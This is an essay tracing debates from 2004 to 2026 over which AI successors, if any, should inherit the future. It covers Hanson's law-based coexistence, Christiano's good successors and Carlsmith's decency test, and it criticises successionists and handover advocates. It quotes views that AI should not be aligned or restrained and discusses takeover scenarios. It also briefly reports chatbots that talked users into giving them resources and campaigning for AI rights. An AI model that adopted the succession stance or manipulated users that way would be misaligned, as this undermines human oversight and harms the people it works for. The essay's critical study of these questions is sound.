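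In 2004 he still expected stars and galaxies to "become our cities", with trillions of inhabitants or more. He gave the six billion people then alive a special place in this future, partly because he valued them and partly because they carried what he called the seed complexity, the source of everyone's later values. He thought they or their descendants would create and become the minds that reconsidered those values. He had once been willing to let a superintelligence use these people for spare atoms if their lives had no objective meaning, but he now included love, fairness, naughtiness and juvenile mischief among the things he wanted to protect, without asking for further justification.

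In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a critic who accuses him of bigotry for wanting to bind the galaxy to the prejudices of some four-limbed animals. He replies that he would be delighted by a civilisation of beings who looked nothing like him, enjoyed pleasures he could not imagine and lived lives he could never understand. He expects such a civilisation if things go well. He fears a universe that nobody would find strange or wonderful, because it contains only paperclips or one moment repeated for ever.

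In this reply, descent matters for a new reason. If human values are as detailed as Yudkowsky believes, a mind is very unlikely to arrive at them by chance and would almost certainly have to get them from human beings, by birth, copying or teaching. But he does not think that posthumans are ours because they come from us, and Finney, who had made the charge of chauvinism ten years earlier, could have agreed with him about that.

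## 2008 to 2024: How closely a successor must share human values

Robin Hanson had been thinking about what our descendants will want since his days among the Extropians. Ten years before Bostrom, he argued in *If Uploads Come First* (*Extropy*, 1994) that cheap copying would drive the incomes of uploads down to subsistence. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) applied similar reasoning to space. If colonists race for unclaimed stars, those who put speed before everything else will end up at the front, whatever their ancestors cared about. Hanson worried less than Bostrom about such competition, and came to argue that our descendants will have values we would dislike whether or not anybody builds an AI.

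In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the arrival of superhuman AI on the blog they shared. Hanson kept writing about it for years, and Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists his articles. Yudkowsky thought that one AI might improve itself so quickly that its goals alone would determine the future. Hanson expected many AIs with many owners, improving at about the pace of the economy around them. In a keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge called these two expectations AI monotheism and AI polytheism. A society can tolerate strange values in one member more easily than in an absolute ruler, so Yudkowsky had more reason than Hanson to insist on shared values.

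During the debate Hanson also explained his opponents' fears psychologically. He said people think about remote events in broad strokes, so they tend to imagine the distant future as one struggle against a united, alien enemy. He thought they overlook the trillions of quirky creatures, not so different from us, who might be enjoying ordinary days in that future. This may well be true of many people, but Yudkowsky also gave an argument for his fear, which has to be answered separately.

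The two men, and the others who joined the dispute over the next fifteen years, disagreed about how much a successor must have in common with us. None of them cared whether it had human genes.

### AI as a descendant

Hanson gave one answer in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), whose title comes from Moravec. He defines your "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. He says that most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least ten thousand years, so he concludes, like Moravec, that machines that inherit our culture are our descendants. People are giving AIs tendencies to express and value things like laughter, love, music, law and liberty because they want AIs to share their world. Hanson expects AIs to pass these tendencies on when they help to build better AIs.

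Hanson adds that natural selection favours instincts to support our descendants, even when they are very strange. If our instincts lead us to fight AIs because they are strange, he thinks we are making "a huge evolutionary mistake".

Moravec could only predict that machines would absorb human culture, but by 2023 engineers were training them on enormous quantities of human writing. The old objection still applies, since a program may express friendship beautifully without valuing it. The appeal to natural selection is even weaker. Selection favours whatever leaves more copies of itself, but that is no reason to want those copies. Few people who use contraception worry that it is also an evolutionary mistake.

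Hanson supports his conclusion with an analogy. Someone might want to stop anybody from leaving Earth, on the grounds that space is so large that its inhabitants will eventually dominate and might kill everyone at home. Hanson objects that no space people exist yet and that they would be our descendants as much as the people on Earth would, so nobody can have an evolutionary reason to side against them. He allows one exception, for people who expect their own descendants to be less well suited to space than other people's. With AI, that exception covers everyone who has children or hopes to, because nobody's grandchildren will be as well suited to an economy of machine minds as the machines are. Hanson can reply only that the machines are our grandchildren too, which assumes the conclusion he set out to prove.

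### How fast human values might drift

A better argument of Hanson's compares AIs with future people instead of present ones. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reconstructs it in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (2024), part of a series on what he calls otherness and control. In Carlsmith's account, people who worry about AI fear future AIs far more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more willing to kill and rob us and to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies both differences. He says that companies will shape AIs to fit into roughly human roles, and that law and social pressure will restrain AIs as they restrain people. He also says that human values have changed enormously and will go on changing, mostly because of competition, chance and economic growth, and very little because people think harder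 about ethics. If he is right, people who fear AIs more than their own remote descendants are merely favouring their own kind.

Small changes in values between generations could add up to a large one, even without any influence from machines. Suppose we could score thousands of possible futures by how much each generation would like them. A correlation of 1 between two generations' scores would mean complete agreement about which futures are better and by how much, while a correlation of 0 would mean that one generation's scores would not help predict the other's. Suppose each generation's scores correlate 0.95 with those of the generation before, which most parents would think very good. If each change is independent of earlier changes, the correlations multiply, so after *n* generations the correlation with ours is 0.95 to the power *n*, or about 0.36 after 20 generations and 0.08 after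 50. At 25 years per generation, our descendants 1,250 years from now would care about almost nothing we care about.

Two replies change these numbers a good deal. The first is that human drift has limits, because every generation inherits much the same psychology. If this fixed psychology accounts for 0.6 of the correlation, and the correlation between parents and children stays at 0.95, the remaining 0.4 must drift faster, being multiplied by 0.875 each generation. The correlation with us after *n* generations is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.875ⁿ, which never falls below 0.6. The second reply is that some changes in values are improvements by our own standards. If people would on reflection approve of half of each generation's change, only the other half counts as a loss, and the factor is about 0.975 instead of 0.95.

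An AI, by contrast, might start with values far from human ones. The table gives it an initial correlation of 0.3, which is invented, like the other figures.

| Assumption | After 20 generations | After 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Human values drift without limit | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| A fixed human psychology accounts for 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| People would approve of half of each change | 0.60 | 0.28 |
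| An AI starts at 0.3 and never changes | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| An AI starts at 0.3 and its successors drift by 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

If nothing limited their drift, human values would take about 24 generations, or six centuries, to move as far from today's values as this AI's values are at the start. If a fixed psychology limited the drift, they would never move that far. Much therefore depends on how much of what people value rests on something that doesn't change, which nobody has measured. Transhumanists are also less entitled than other people to reply that a shared psychology limits drift, because it does so only while people keep it, and More's posthumans would be able to change their motives.

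Hanson often points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not stop their descendants from becoming us. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because nearly every being is glad that nobody replaced it with something else. If we carelessly created a civilisation devoted to maximising suffering, its members would be glad we hadn't interfered. He asks instead whether the Greeks would be glad, once they understood us. Perhaps we could convince Aristotle that slavery is wrong. If so, he would have defeated his own deeper aims by keeping later generations from abolishing it.

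But Hanson can't use this story, because he denies that reasoning drove the change. He seems to hold that the Greeks would be horrified by us however long they reflected, and also that we should be as relaxed about our descendants as we wish the Greeks had been about theirs. Anyone who accepts both views accepts a future that would horrify them even if they fully understood it. As Carlsmith says, people could just as well respond to the evidence of drift by taking more care over the values of future humans. He admits that controlling future people in this way makes him uncomfortable, and credits Hanson with noticing the problem.

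### Law instead of shared values

Hanson would rather rely on law than on shared values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) he imagines a time when robots are so much more capable than people that we have hardly any skills to sell them. He compares our position to that of someone choosing a country to retire to. Retirees need the locals to respect property, so that their savings are safe, but don't need them to have similar tastes. If robots keep the peace with us by the same law they use among themselves, Hanson thinks humans could have a long and prosperous future, with enough income for "a comfortable if not central place" from which to watch. He would tolerate a wide range of values in robots that kept the law.

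A reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI’s values are?*, grants Hanson part of this. Two people who each value their own pleasure gain nothing from sharing that value, since each wants pleasure for himself. But people who hope for a friendly AI want a machine that cares about *their* pleasure. The reply compares what people gain by trading with the world economy with what they would gain if the economy's highest goal were to please them. This is a fair point about what would be best, but Hanson was asking what people could safely settle for.

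It is doubtful that law would protect humans well enough. A retiree's savings are secure partly because the locals expect to grow old themselves, and because the police and courts will take the retiree's side. Carlsmith objects that Hanson assumes too readily that legal and social incentives will still bind AIs once they hold most of the hard power. One of Carlsmith's readers defended Hanson by arguing that AIs may never unite against us. Clever people could in principle unite to defeat everyone else, but they have no common cause, and a plotter risks exposure with each new recruit. The same might be true of AIs. But newcomers can dispossess people without being united. The European powers fought each other in the Americas for centuries and still took most of the land from the people living there.

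Even a perfect law would protect only what people already own. Nobody owns the other stars, so Hanson's law gives little guidance on what the robots should do with them.

### Christiano on good successors

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked which unaligned AIs we could be happy to see flourish across the universe. He calls an AI "aligned" if it is trying to do what its operators want, so an unaligned AI might still have admirable goals. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with an aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must produce a future worth at least 90. Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs might recover about a quarter of the value people would lose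 by failing at alignment, but said that more thought could lower that estimate to zero or raise it above 90 per cent.

Christiano wanted people to separate the question of whether an AI is conscious and deserves kind treatment from the question of whether fulfilling its preferences would make the universe better. Cruel people, for example, deserve kind treatment, but fulfilling their preferences would not make the universe better. He worried that compassionate people who argued for the welfare of AIs would come to be happy with whatever AIs chose to do. Companies could make this mistake more likely, since they would soon be able to build AIs that were very good at seeming sympathetic.

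People who expect to be happy with AI descendants usually compare them with children. Christiano suggests that comparing them with corporations would be just as accurate, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies in pursuit of something like profit. He doesn't claim that this comparison is right either, only that neither settles the question. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later response, argues that people's low expectations of such AIs come largely from the stereotype of the paperclip maximiser and from an assumption that AIs will have alien or random preferences unless someone makes extraordinary efforts to prevent it. Christiano's corporation is a better reply to this objection than the paperclip maximiser would be, because people build real corporations without designing them to be alien.

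Christiano warns that his own example of a good successor is crazy. Engineers simulate a planet and wait for evolution to produce an intelligent species. When its civilisation is slightly less mature than ours, they show it the real world and hand over control. Its members would run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than we do, and Christiano thinks they would face an easier alignment problem than ours. Their values would differ from ours but would have developed in much the same way. He doubts that the moral worth of a civilisation depends on fine details of its history, such as whether its planet was a tenth smaller.

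Christiano's reason for giving them control is the golden rule. If every civilisation in the universe did the same, they would change places, which he thinks is much better than each running a 10 per cent risk of extinction. But selfish civilisations would accept control and never pass it on, so the engineers should first test whether the simulated people would make the same offer to others. If only one civilisation in ten passes, the engineers would have to run about ten simulations. Christiano adds that even selfish people might be persuaded, because we can't be sure that we aren't inside such a simulation, with someone watching to see whether we are generous.

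One reader objected that predicting how an alien society would behave might be about as hard as alignment itself. Another said that an AI we would gladly hand the universe to must already share our values at some level, so Christiano was calling it unaligned only because nobody had aligned it on purpose. That reader seems right about the word "unaligned", but Christiano's question still has substance, because he had described a successor that qualifies by being fair to strangers and coming from a history like ours, though it might share none of our particular tastes. He saw good successors as a Plan B and still wanted people to build an aligned AI if they could, since they could then go on thinking before they did anything irrevocable.

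### Soares on cosmopolitan values

Nate Soares, of the institute Yudkowsky had founded, often met people who took "we need to align AI" to mean that machines must share parochial human tastes. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares (2023) replies that he would count it as a win if weird artificial minds filled the future with their own sort of fun, even if he could barely understand some of it. He likes vanilla ice cream but doesn't need AIs to like it. He wants them to share his broader wish that everyone have ice cream they enjoy and that alien minds get alien satisfactions.

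Soares thinks this wish, generous towards minds of every kind, is as peculiar to humans as the taste for vanilla, although people who have it can easily suppose that any intelligent mind would arrive at it. An ant queen doesn't become fond of us because we are fond of her and hope she gets what she wants. So somebody has to put the wish into AIs. Yudkowsky had made the same point about kindness and source code, and Soares directs it at people who share Finney's dislike of chauvinism. He shares their ideal and says it is "wholly at risk". He also wants somebody to be there to enjoy things, and compares the difference to that between an empty gallery and one with a visitor. His successors therefore need broad values and consciousness, but hardly any of our narrower preferences.

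Christiano accepted that such values don't arise automatically, but he thought they might arise easily. In the comments he argued that humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for them. An AI in control of the galaxies would need only a trace of this attitude to leave us alive, because a trillionth of its resources would be plenty. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on so many accidents of our history that aliens might have a 5 per cent chance of developing it and machine learning systems practically none. Christiano doubted that kindness is so rare. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about half, and he considered a takeover a mistake to avoid even if it didn't.

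Soares doubted that even human kindness is of the right sort. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but he would rather spend the money on fish who ended up learning the meaning of friendship, even though the fish might not welcome this. Christiano answered that ordinary people who found that their help was unwelcome would try something else. Soares has the harder case to make about normal human behaviour, since most people do know how to leave a creature alone. But other commenters questioned whether a little kindness would be enough. One loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, yet would not mind if the future contained no chickens. Another asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness should not also have a trillionth part of some nastier human trait, such as enjoying power over others.

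Slight kindness in an AI would mainly affect whether people survive. An AI that left us a comfortable solar system and used the rest of the universe to make paperclips would meet Christiano's minimum, but Soares would still think nearly everything had been lost.

### Whether other people would pass

If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky believed, small differences between a successor's values and ours could be fatal. Carlsmith asked what this implies about other humans.

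The reasoning behind it concerns very powerful optimisers. If the scores from two sets of values had a correlation of 0.95 across all possible futures, and followed a bell curve, a successor who picked the best future by its own values would get us about 95 per cent of the way from the average future to our best one, which would be excellent. The fear is that the correlation holds among familiar options but breaks down among extreme ones. Carlsmith borrows Scott Alexander's comparison to train lines in the San Francisco area, which share a stretch of track before one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, utilitarians and believers in strict rights agree that people should give to the poor and not steal from them, but they would want very different things if they could rearrange every atom in the universe.

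But this applies to people as much as to machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future that repeated one perfect experience for ever, or in which everyone lived in a convincing illusion. Yudkowsky had offered both as examples of futures that had lost almost all their worth. By his standard, these friends would be paperclip maximisers if they still held their views on reflection. Classical utilitarians with slightly different theories of pleasure might be paperclip maximisers to each other. Egoists certainly want different things, because each wants everything for himself. Carlsmith even imagines someone who trusts only his present self, because reading a book tomorrow might change him.

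Yudkowsky did not believe any of this, and could answer that human beings have bodies, genes and upbringings in common and would come to agree on reflection. Carlsmith calls that a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Still, he doesn't conclude that people are all monsters to one another. Requiring an exact match in values is probably a mistake if it rules out one's friends. Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips if they became superintelligent, and suggests that we may also learn something about AIs from whatever makes this true.

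### Decency as the test

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith draws on the ways people already live with neighbours who want different things. He separates two fears about AI that writers on the subject usually treat as one. One is that AIs will kill us, rob us and overthrow our governments. The other is that they will come to steer the future and fill it with things we find worthless.

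Carlsmith tests the second fear on its own by imagining a sect of humans who like paperclips. They appeared in the 1960s, and they are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding. They spend their spare money on making paperclips, which they keep in neatly stacked boxes in their backyards. Liberal societies have no more objection to such people than to stamp collectors or Mormons. But the sect is also cleverer and harder working than everyone else, and it grows through fair dealing alone until it will soon control most of the future. Carlsmith stipulates that the sect will never turn on anyone and that everybody else will keep a very large backyard, but the galaxies will become paperclips.

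Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a different kind of wrong from murder. People may use force against an invader that they may not use against someone who honestly outbids them for empty land, and nobody on Earth owns the distant galaxies. A successor therefore faces two tests. To deserve a place in our society, and some influence over it, a being has to behave decently, which means respecting others' lives, property and freedom, and not keeping slaves or torturing anyone, even on its own territory. It also has to care about something worth caring about, such as joy, beauty or love, if it is to make the future good. Carlsmith doesn't claim that decency is universal or easy to define, and he stresses that he doesn't expect real misaligned AIs to resemble his sect.

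Carlsmith also thinks decency places demands on us. If AIs with human-level intelligence and morally important interests were already living among us, he would probably include them when working out humanity's volition, which Yudkowsky's proposal had limited to humans. Excluding them because their values differ would be awkward, since the same reason would exclude many people. He is even open to tolerating AIs that are not conscious, partly because aliens with a slightly different concept of consciousness might decide that *we* lack it. In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, he said that current methods of training AIs would be unacceptable if used on humans. He balanced this with the story of Timothy Treadwell, an environmentalist who tried to live gently among grizzly bears and was eaten by one.

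The sect example is persuasive because the sect's members are human, so we readily believe they would behave well. Carlsmith had to stipulate that they would stay decent after gaining power, and Hanson's law-abiding robots need the same assumption. With a real AI, someone would have to find out whether the assumption was true. A willingness to keep promises to the weak is itself a value, and by Soares's reasoning an AI won't acquire it by default either.

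### Alexander's conditions

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander was less willing to do without consciousness. His *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) describes two futures in which machines inherit the galaxy. In one, robots and cyborgs leave Earth with their own hopes and squabbles, and make art as incomprehensible to us as *Ulysses* would be to a caveman. In the other, an unconscious paperclip maximiser kills everyone and destroys the records of human history to use their atoms. He expects reality to fall in between, and asks what would make it more like the first.

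He puts consciousness first on his list, because losing it for ever might be a total loss. He would also find successors easier to accept if they were clearly many individuals rather than one hive mind, and if they had art, philosophy and curiosity. He is not sure AIs would have these by default. Any machine with a goal will study physics, but music may be a by-product of odd features of the human brain, and intense optimisation for one goal could remove it. None of these conditions requires a successor to agree with us about much. They resemble the capacity criterion, except that skill at reasoning is not enough.

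Some transhumanists would avoid the problem by merging with the machines, as Vinge had half hoped. Alexander is skeptical of merging because people have always preferred to hold their tools, even though surgeons could implant swords in their arms. He also points to chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster with a computer could beat a computer alone, but after that the human added nothing. Alexander expects that by the time anyone knows how to merge a brain with an AI, the AI will work better without the brain.

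Alexander is still uneasy about replacement even when all his conditions are met. If a fleet of conscious, artistic aliens were coming to kill us and take the Earth, he would want humanity to fight. He bets that even Larry Page would, though the Google cofounder reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Alexander notes that nobody thinks Native Americans were racist for not wanting colonists to wipe them out. He concludes that the rights to life, liberty and property matter more than how impressive the newcomers are, and he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace us by force. This is Bostrom's objection to exchanging six billion people for six billion others, but Alexander also takes the aliens' willingness to kill as evidence that they are not as superior as they think.

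None of these writers discussed the four test cases that open this history, but their writing implies answers to most of them. The first row shows the requirement that a successor's values match human values exactly, which Carlsmith examines and rejects.

| Position | What a successor must share | A: descendants with abhorrent values | B: uploads of living people | C: machines raised in human culture | D: capable machine, arbitrary goal |
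|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | All our values, in detail | Fails | Passes only until values drift | Almost certainly fails | Fails |
| Hanson | Cultural descent, and a law that protects both sides | Ours, and tolerable if the law restrains them | Passes | Passes | Unlikely to arise; tolerable if law-abiding |
| Christiano | Goals worth fulfilling; fairness to strangers and a history like ours may be enough | Fails | Probably passes | Uncertain: they may resemble children or PepsiCo | Fails |
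| Soares | Broad care for others' happiness, and consciousness | Fails | Passes while they keep that care | Passes only if designers succeed in instilling it | Fails |
| Carlsmith | Decency to live with us; worthwhile aims as well for a good future | Fails if they act on their cruelty | Passes if they stay decent | Passes the first test if decent | Tolerable if decent, but would waste the galaxies |
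| Alexander | Consciousness, individuality, curiosity and art, with no takeover by force | Fails if they violate others' rights | Passes if conscious and peaceful | Passes if it meets every condition | Fails |

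## 2023 to 2026: Advocates of AI succession, their critics and the dispute over origins

Scott Alexander wanted humanity to resist even conscious, artistic successors if they came by force. By the time he wrote, some people in the AI industry were openly arguing that humanity should give way to AI. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, named their view successionism, and journalists adopted the word. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Torres (2026) quotes Sigal Samuel's definition in Vox, which says successionists think that AI is our rightful heir and could become our moral superior, so it would be wrong to restrain the machines or even to align them with human values. Yudkowsky opposed built-in rules for much the same reason in 1996. He later decided that a machine would have no good values unless people supplied them.

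### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, holds symposia and hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invite-only symposium in September 2025 at which Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, protested that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him "a brave man for entering this room". WIRED covered a similar gathering of about a hundred people in San Francisco. The Center for Genetics and Society reposted that report. Faggella had built the San Francisco event around his view that the moral aim of advanced AI should be a mind so powerful and wise that people would happily let it decide the future of life in humanity's place.

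This sounds like a test of what people prefer, but Faggella also has a view about what they ought to prefer. His written definition, in TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, lists capability, intelligence and survival, and only "subsequently" moral value. That is close to the capacity criterion, which Moravec used in a 1994 talk, along with the phrase "worthy successor".

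Faggella calls what matters "potentia", a Latin word for power. Shapiro (2026), who used to believe in succession, writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that potentia is, as far as he can tell, "the spark of life", and that Faggella thinks we have a duty to give rise to a superior species and then step aside. A more sympathetic reader takes potentia to mean life growing more complex while respecting the individuality of the people in it. On that reading, Faggella is asking what kind of process should govern the future, and the answer might be a democracy that still includes humans.

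These readings differ sharply on the copy-making machine of case D, which has a great deal of power and would survive almost anything but would leave the universe much simpler than before. Lyle Burkhead asked in what units anyone could measure More's "extropy", and the question applies equally to potentia.

Some of Faggella's own remarks support the cruder reading. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) quotes a post in which Faggella calls "dumb apes forever" a poor ending for life on Earth, and another about a kind of being "above man as man is above rodents". The rodent comparison seems unlikely to win the glad consent he wants from people, because humans surpass rodents in every skill that his definition mentions and rodents have had little reason to be glad of it.

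Not everyone who appears on his podcast accepts his standard. The title of his interview with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them*, appeals to shared values. Joe Carlsmith's episode, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, proposes a civilisation as the successor instead of a machine. People can therefore agree that a successor should be worthy but mean quite different things by "worthy".

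### Offspring, bootloaders and thermodynamics

Richard Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his view that "succession to AI is inevitable", that the machines may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. Kulveit quotes Sutton as saying that we guide and teach our children rather than treat them as machines to control, and that in the end "they grow into their own beings".

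Sutton's standard for a successor in these remarks is descent from us. He doesn't require it to share our values, and he names no ability that would make it deserve our place. Moravec and Finney made the same argument, but Sutton's research gives him weaker grounds for it than they had. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which he wrote with David Silver, predicts that future AI agents will learn mainly from their own experience and much less from human data. Moravec called robots our children because they would inherit human culture, and an agent that learned chess, chemistry and persuasion by trial and error would inherit rather little of it.

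The claim of inevitability doesn't support Sutton's advice either. If nothing can prevent succession, resistance is futile but does no great harm. If resistance could delay succession or change its form, people have a choice and need a reason to follow his advice. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, whom Kulveit also quotes, say that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. Vinge had also argued in 1993 that competition would defeat any ban, but concluded that people should think hard about the initial conditions they could still influence.

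In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus found the post terrifying. Larry Page had reportedly called Musk a "specieist". Read strictly, the post doesn't require anybody to die, since a bootloader stays on the disk after it has run. But by the post's standard, humanity succeeds because of what comes afterwards, and the successor only has to be intelligent.

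Effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to speed up technology, offers an even less human standard. One of its founders, who posts as Beff Jezos, argues from thermodynamics that futures are more likely if matter in them captures more free energy and turns it into entropy, and that people should help this process along. Bostrom's example of the plague that kills every mammal already counters this kind of argument. It is also odd to argue that people should help a process that follows from physical law.

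Case D is a hard test for all four.

| Advocate | What the successor needs | Would the copy-making machine qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Faggella | Potentia, or power and wisdom | Yes if power is enough; no if wisdom includes choosing good ends |
| Sutton | Descent from its human makers | Yes, because engineers made it |
| Musk | Superintelligence that spreads to the stars | Yes, if it needs the stars for materials |
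| Beff Jezos | Capturing and using more energy | Yes, and it would do very well |

Any of them might protest that this is not the machine he has in mind. Kulveit thinks successionists often retreat in this way, defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then writing as though they had defended the forms that are likely if nobody intervenes.

### Handing control to a benevolent AI

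Humans might lose control over the future to AI, and they might also lose their place as the beings whose experiences make the future good or bad. If a benevolent machine governed a world full of happy people, they would have lost control but kept that place. Much of the argument in 2026 was about this possibility. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should give ultimate control over its direction to some all-powerful AI.

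Forethought, a research organisation, has published a case for such a handoff that depends heavily on reflection. Its premises are that AIs will make much better decisions than people on many important subjects, and that AIs should be willing to revise their values in response to careful philosophy. According to this argument, an AI that locked in something close to current human values would probably miss almost all the value the future could contain.

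Yudkowsky had feared that a successor that copied human values too carelessly would lose nearly all of that value, whereas Forethought argues that the danger is a successor that copies them too faithfully. The two fears are compatible if the right target is what people would value on reflection, because a machine could miss it either by starting with the wrong values or by never revising the ones it started with. They conflict if reflection leads the AIs to conclusions that no human would reach. Forethought treats this as a separate concern, that AIs might discover moral truths so strange that acting on them would be bad by current human values. Someone who would accept those truths anyway has given up the value criterion and returned to the young Yudkowsky's trust in the Powers.

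Alexander has himself defended one form of handover. According to Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, he wrote that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, we should simply tell it to "arrange the universe as you see fit". This is consistent with his wish to fight the artistic aliens, who were willing to kill. But by stipulating benevolence, he assumes that someone has solved the problem alignment researchers are working on. Giving this instruction to a machine that only seemed benevolent would be disastrous, and no one yet has a reliable way to tell whether a machine's benevolence is real.

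Zhou is uneasy about what people lose even when an AI treats them kindly. He connects this with smaller experiences, such as watching a speaker present slides that an AI had obviously written. A friend of his spent a couple of days prompting the AI model Claude to optimise a speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a game he had never speedrun, and set a world record. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) has a similar worry about whole societies. Three weeks after she moved to San Francisco, an employee of a large AI company told her that he could see no future other than permanent human disempowerment under an AI, and that this was at least much better than everyone dying. She objects that even the optimistic visions leave little room for people to determine their own lives.

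An advocate of shared values can answer part of this objection. If people value running their own affairs, a machine that shared their values would let them, and Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal was meant to let humanity go on deciding. But self-determination differs from most other goods because nobody else can provide it for you. If a machine arranged the world so that people always made the choices it had foreseen and approved, it would satisfy a list of values that included "people make choices", but most people would still feel cheated if they found out.

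It is unclear how many people favour handover. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community does, and he calls the idea extremely unpopular with the general public. In late November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejected the suggestion that he or his company supports it. Williams doesn't believe him, and argues that it is reasonable to infer support from Amodei's essays and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. That inference is weaker evidence than a plain denial unless the essays endorse permanent AI control, and describing a world in which machines do most of the work doesn't amount to endorsing it.

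### Why the idea might spread

Kulveit calls successionism false and dangerous, but his essay is mostly about why people might come to believe it. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its experience and tries to reduce its errors. Conflicts between a person's beliefs also produce a kind of error, which people feel as discomfort, so they welcome ideas that remove the conflict. If many people have the same conflict, an idea that resolves it can spread whether or not it is true.

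Kulveit thinks people who build AI face an especially sharp conflict. They know the arguments that powerful AI may be catastrophic, but they are working to make it more powerful and want to think of themselves as good. It is also sad to expect machines to make your achievements obsolete, and unpleasant to be on the losing side of history. Successionism relieves all of these discomforts by presenting the builder as a hero and the catastrophe as a triumph. Kulveit expects it to appeal most to those closest to the work, though he admits that most of them resolve the conflict in other ways, such as telling themselves that it is better for the good guys to build it first.

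He thinks cultures rarely invent new ideas for such a purpose and usually recombine old ones. The existing material he lists includes contempt for humanity, campaigns against racism and speciesism, the comparison with children, and the belief that history has a direction. He adds that chatbots can now spread ideas themselves, and that those that claim to be conscious or form attachments with users may win attention and resources for views that favour AI.

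A commenter on the essay objected that it is bad form to psychologise your opponents before answering their arguments. He thought one could write nearly the same essay about the fear of AI, and that Kulveit had given one side a new way to attack the other. He would have preferred a neutral essay on how ideologies spread, then a rebuttal of successionism, and only then an explanation of its appeal. Another reader strongly disagreed, because he thought people in the industry who want to replace humanity are dangerous and it helps to know how they come to think so. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about the spread of ideas about AI doom, and accepted that he should have used several examples.

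The commenter is right that the explanation proves nothing about whether successionism is true. It also only partly fits the history. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988 and Finney defended robot heirs on a mailing list in 2001, when hardly anyone expected to build a superhuman machine soon and programmers had little guilt to explain away. Finney even thought the position was unpopular. Kulveit's theory is better suited to explaining why an old idea found a new audience after 2023, and his own quotation from Moravec is consistent with using it that way.

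He does give some direct arguments in an appendix. He argues that humans could become far wiser, individually and collectively, so it would be foolish to hand over the future before improving ourselves. He also argues that people alive today have no right to make an extinction-level decision for everyone who might live later. Finally, he warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. Some versions of ChatGPT-4o had already talked users into giving them resources and campaigning for AI rights, and few people would want that chatbot to run the universe. This argument is a serious problem for Faggella's test, since a sufficiently persuasive machine could make people gladly prefer it whatever its merits.

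### Forests and families

Opponents of succession have also attacked the idea that anyone can say what makes human life valuable and then look for more of it elsewhere. In one of their examples, a visitor offers to replace a forest with something much "forestier", made of plastic plants and drones. You say you like real plants because they grow, smell pleasant, shelter insects and rustle in the wind. He promises to build plastic ones that do all of this even more, and calls your attachment to the old kind backward. But his version would lack anything you forgot to list. The example is meant to make us suspicious of anyone who offers to do the same with love or happiness, which are even harder to define.

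This is Yudkowsky's argument about fragile value, with a conclusion he might not have drawn. He wanted machines to learn human values in more detail, while the opponent of succession doubts that any description of them could be good enough to justify replacing humans.

Several readers thought the example unfair. One said that plastic is a poor example of an improvement. Loggers have cut 96 per cent of the old-growth redwoods on America's West Coast, and the American chestnut, once among the most important trees in the East, is functionally extinct, so the forests people now defend are already diminished. The reader described a better forest, with trees as large as redwoods, natural handholds for climbing, peaches, walnuts, glowing mushrooms and no ticks. He would be delighted if it existed somewhere, but he wouldn't want it to replace every forest on Earth.

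He also imagined someone in fifty years who comes to know an AI as compassionate, intelligent and poetic, and would rather have it as a descendant than have children. That person is making an ordinary judgement about someone they know, without trying to maximise anything, and the value criterion would allow it. But the choice concerns only their own line, and does little to settle whether everyone else's should end.

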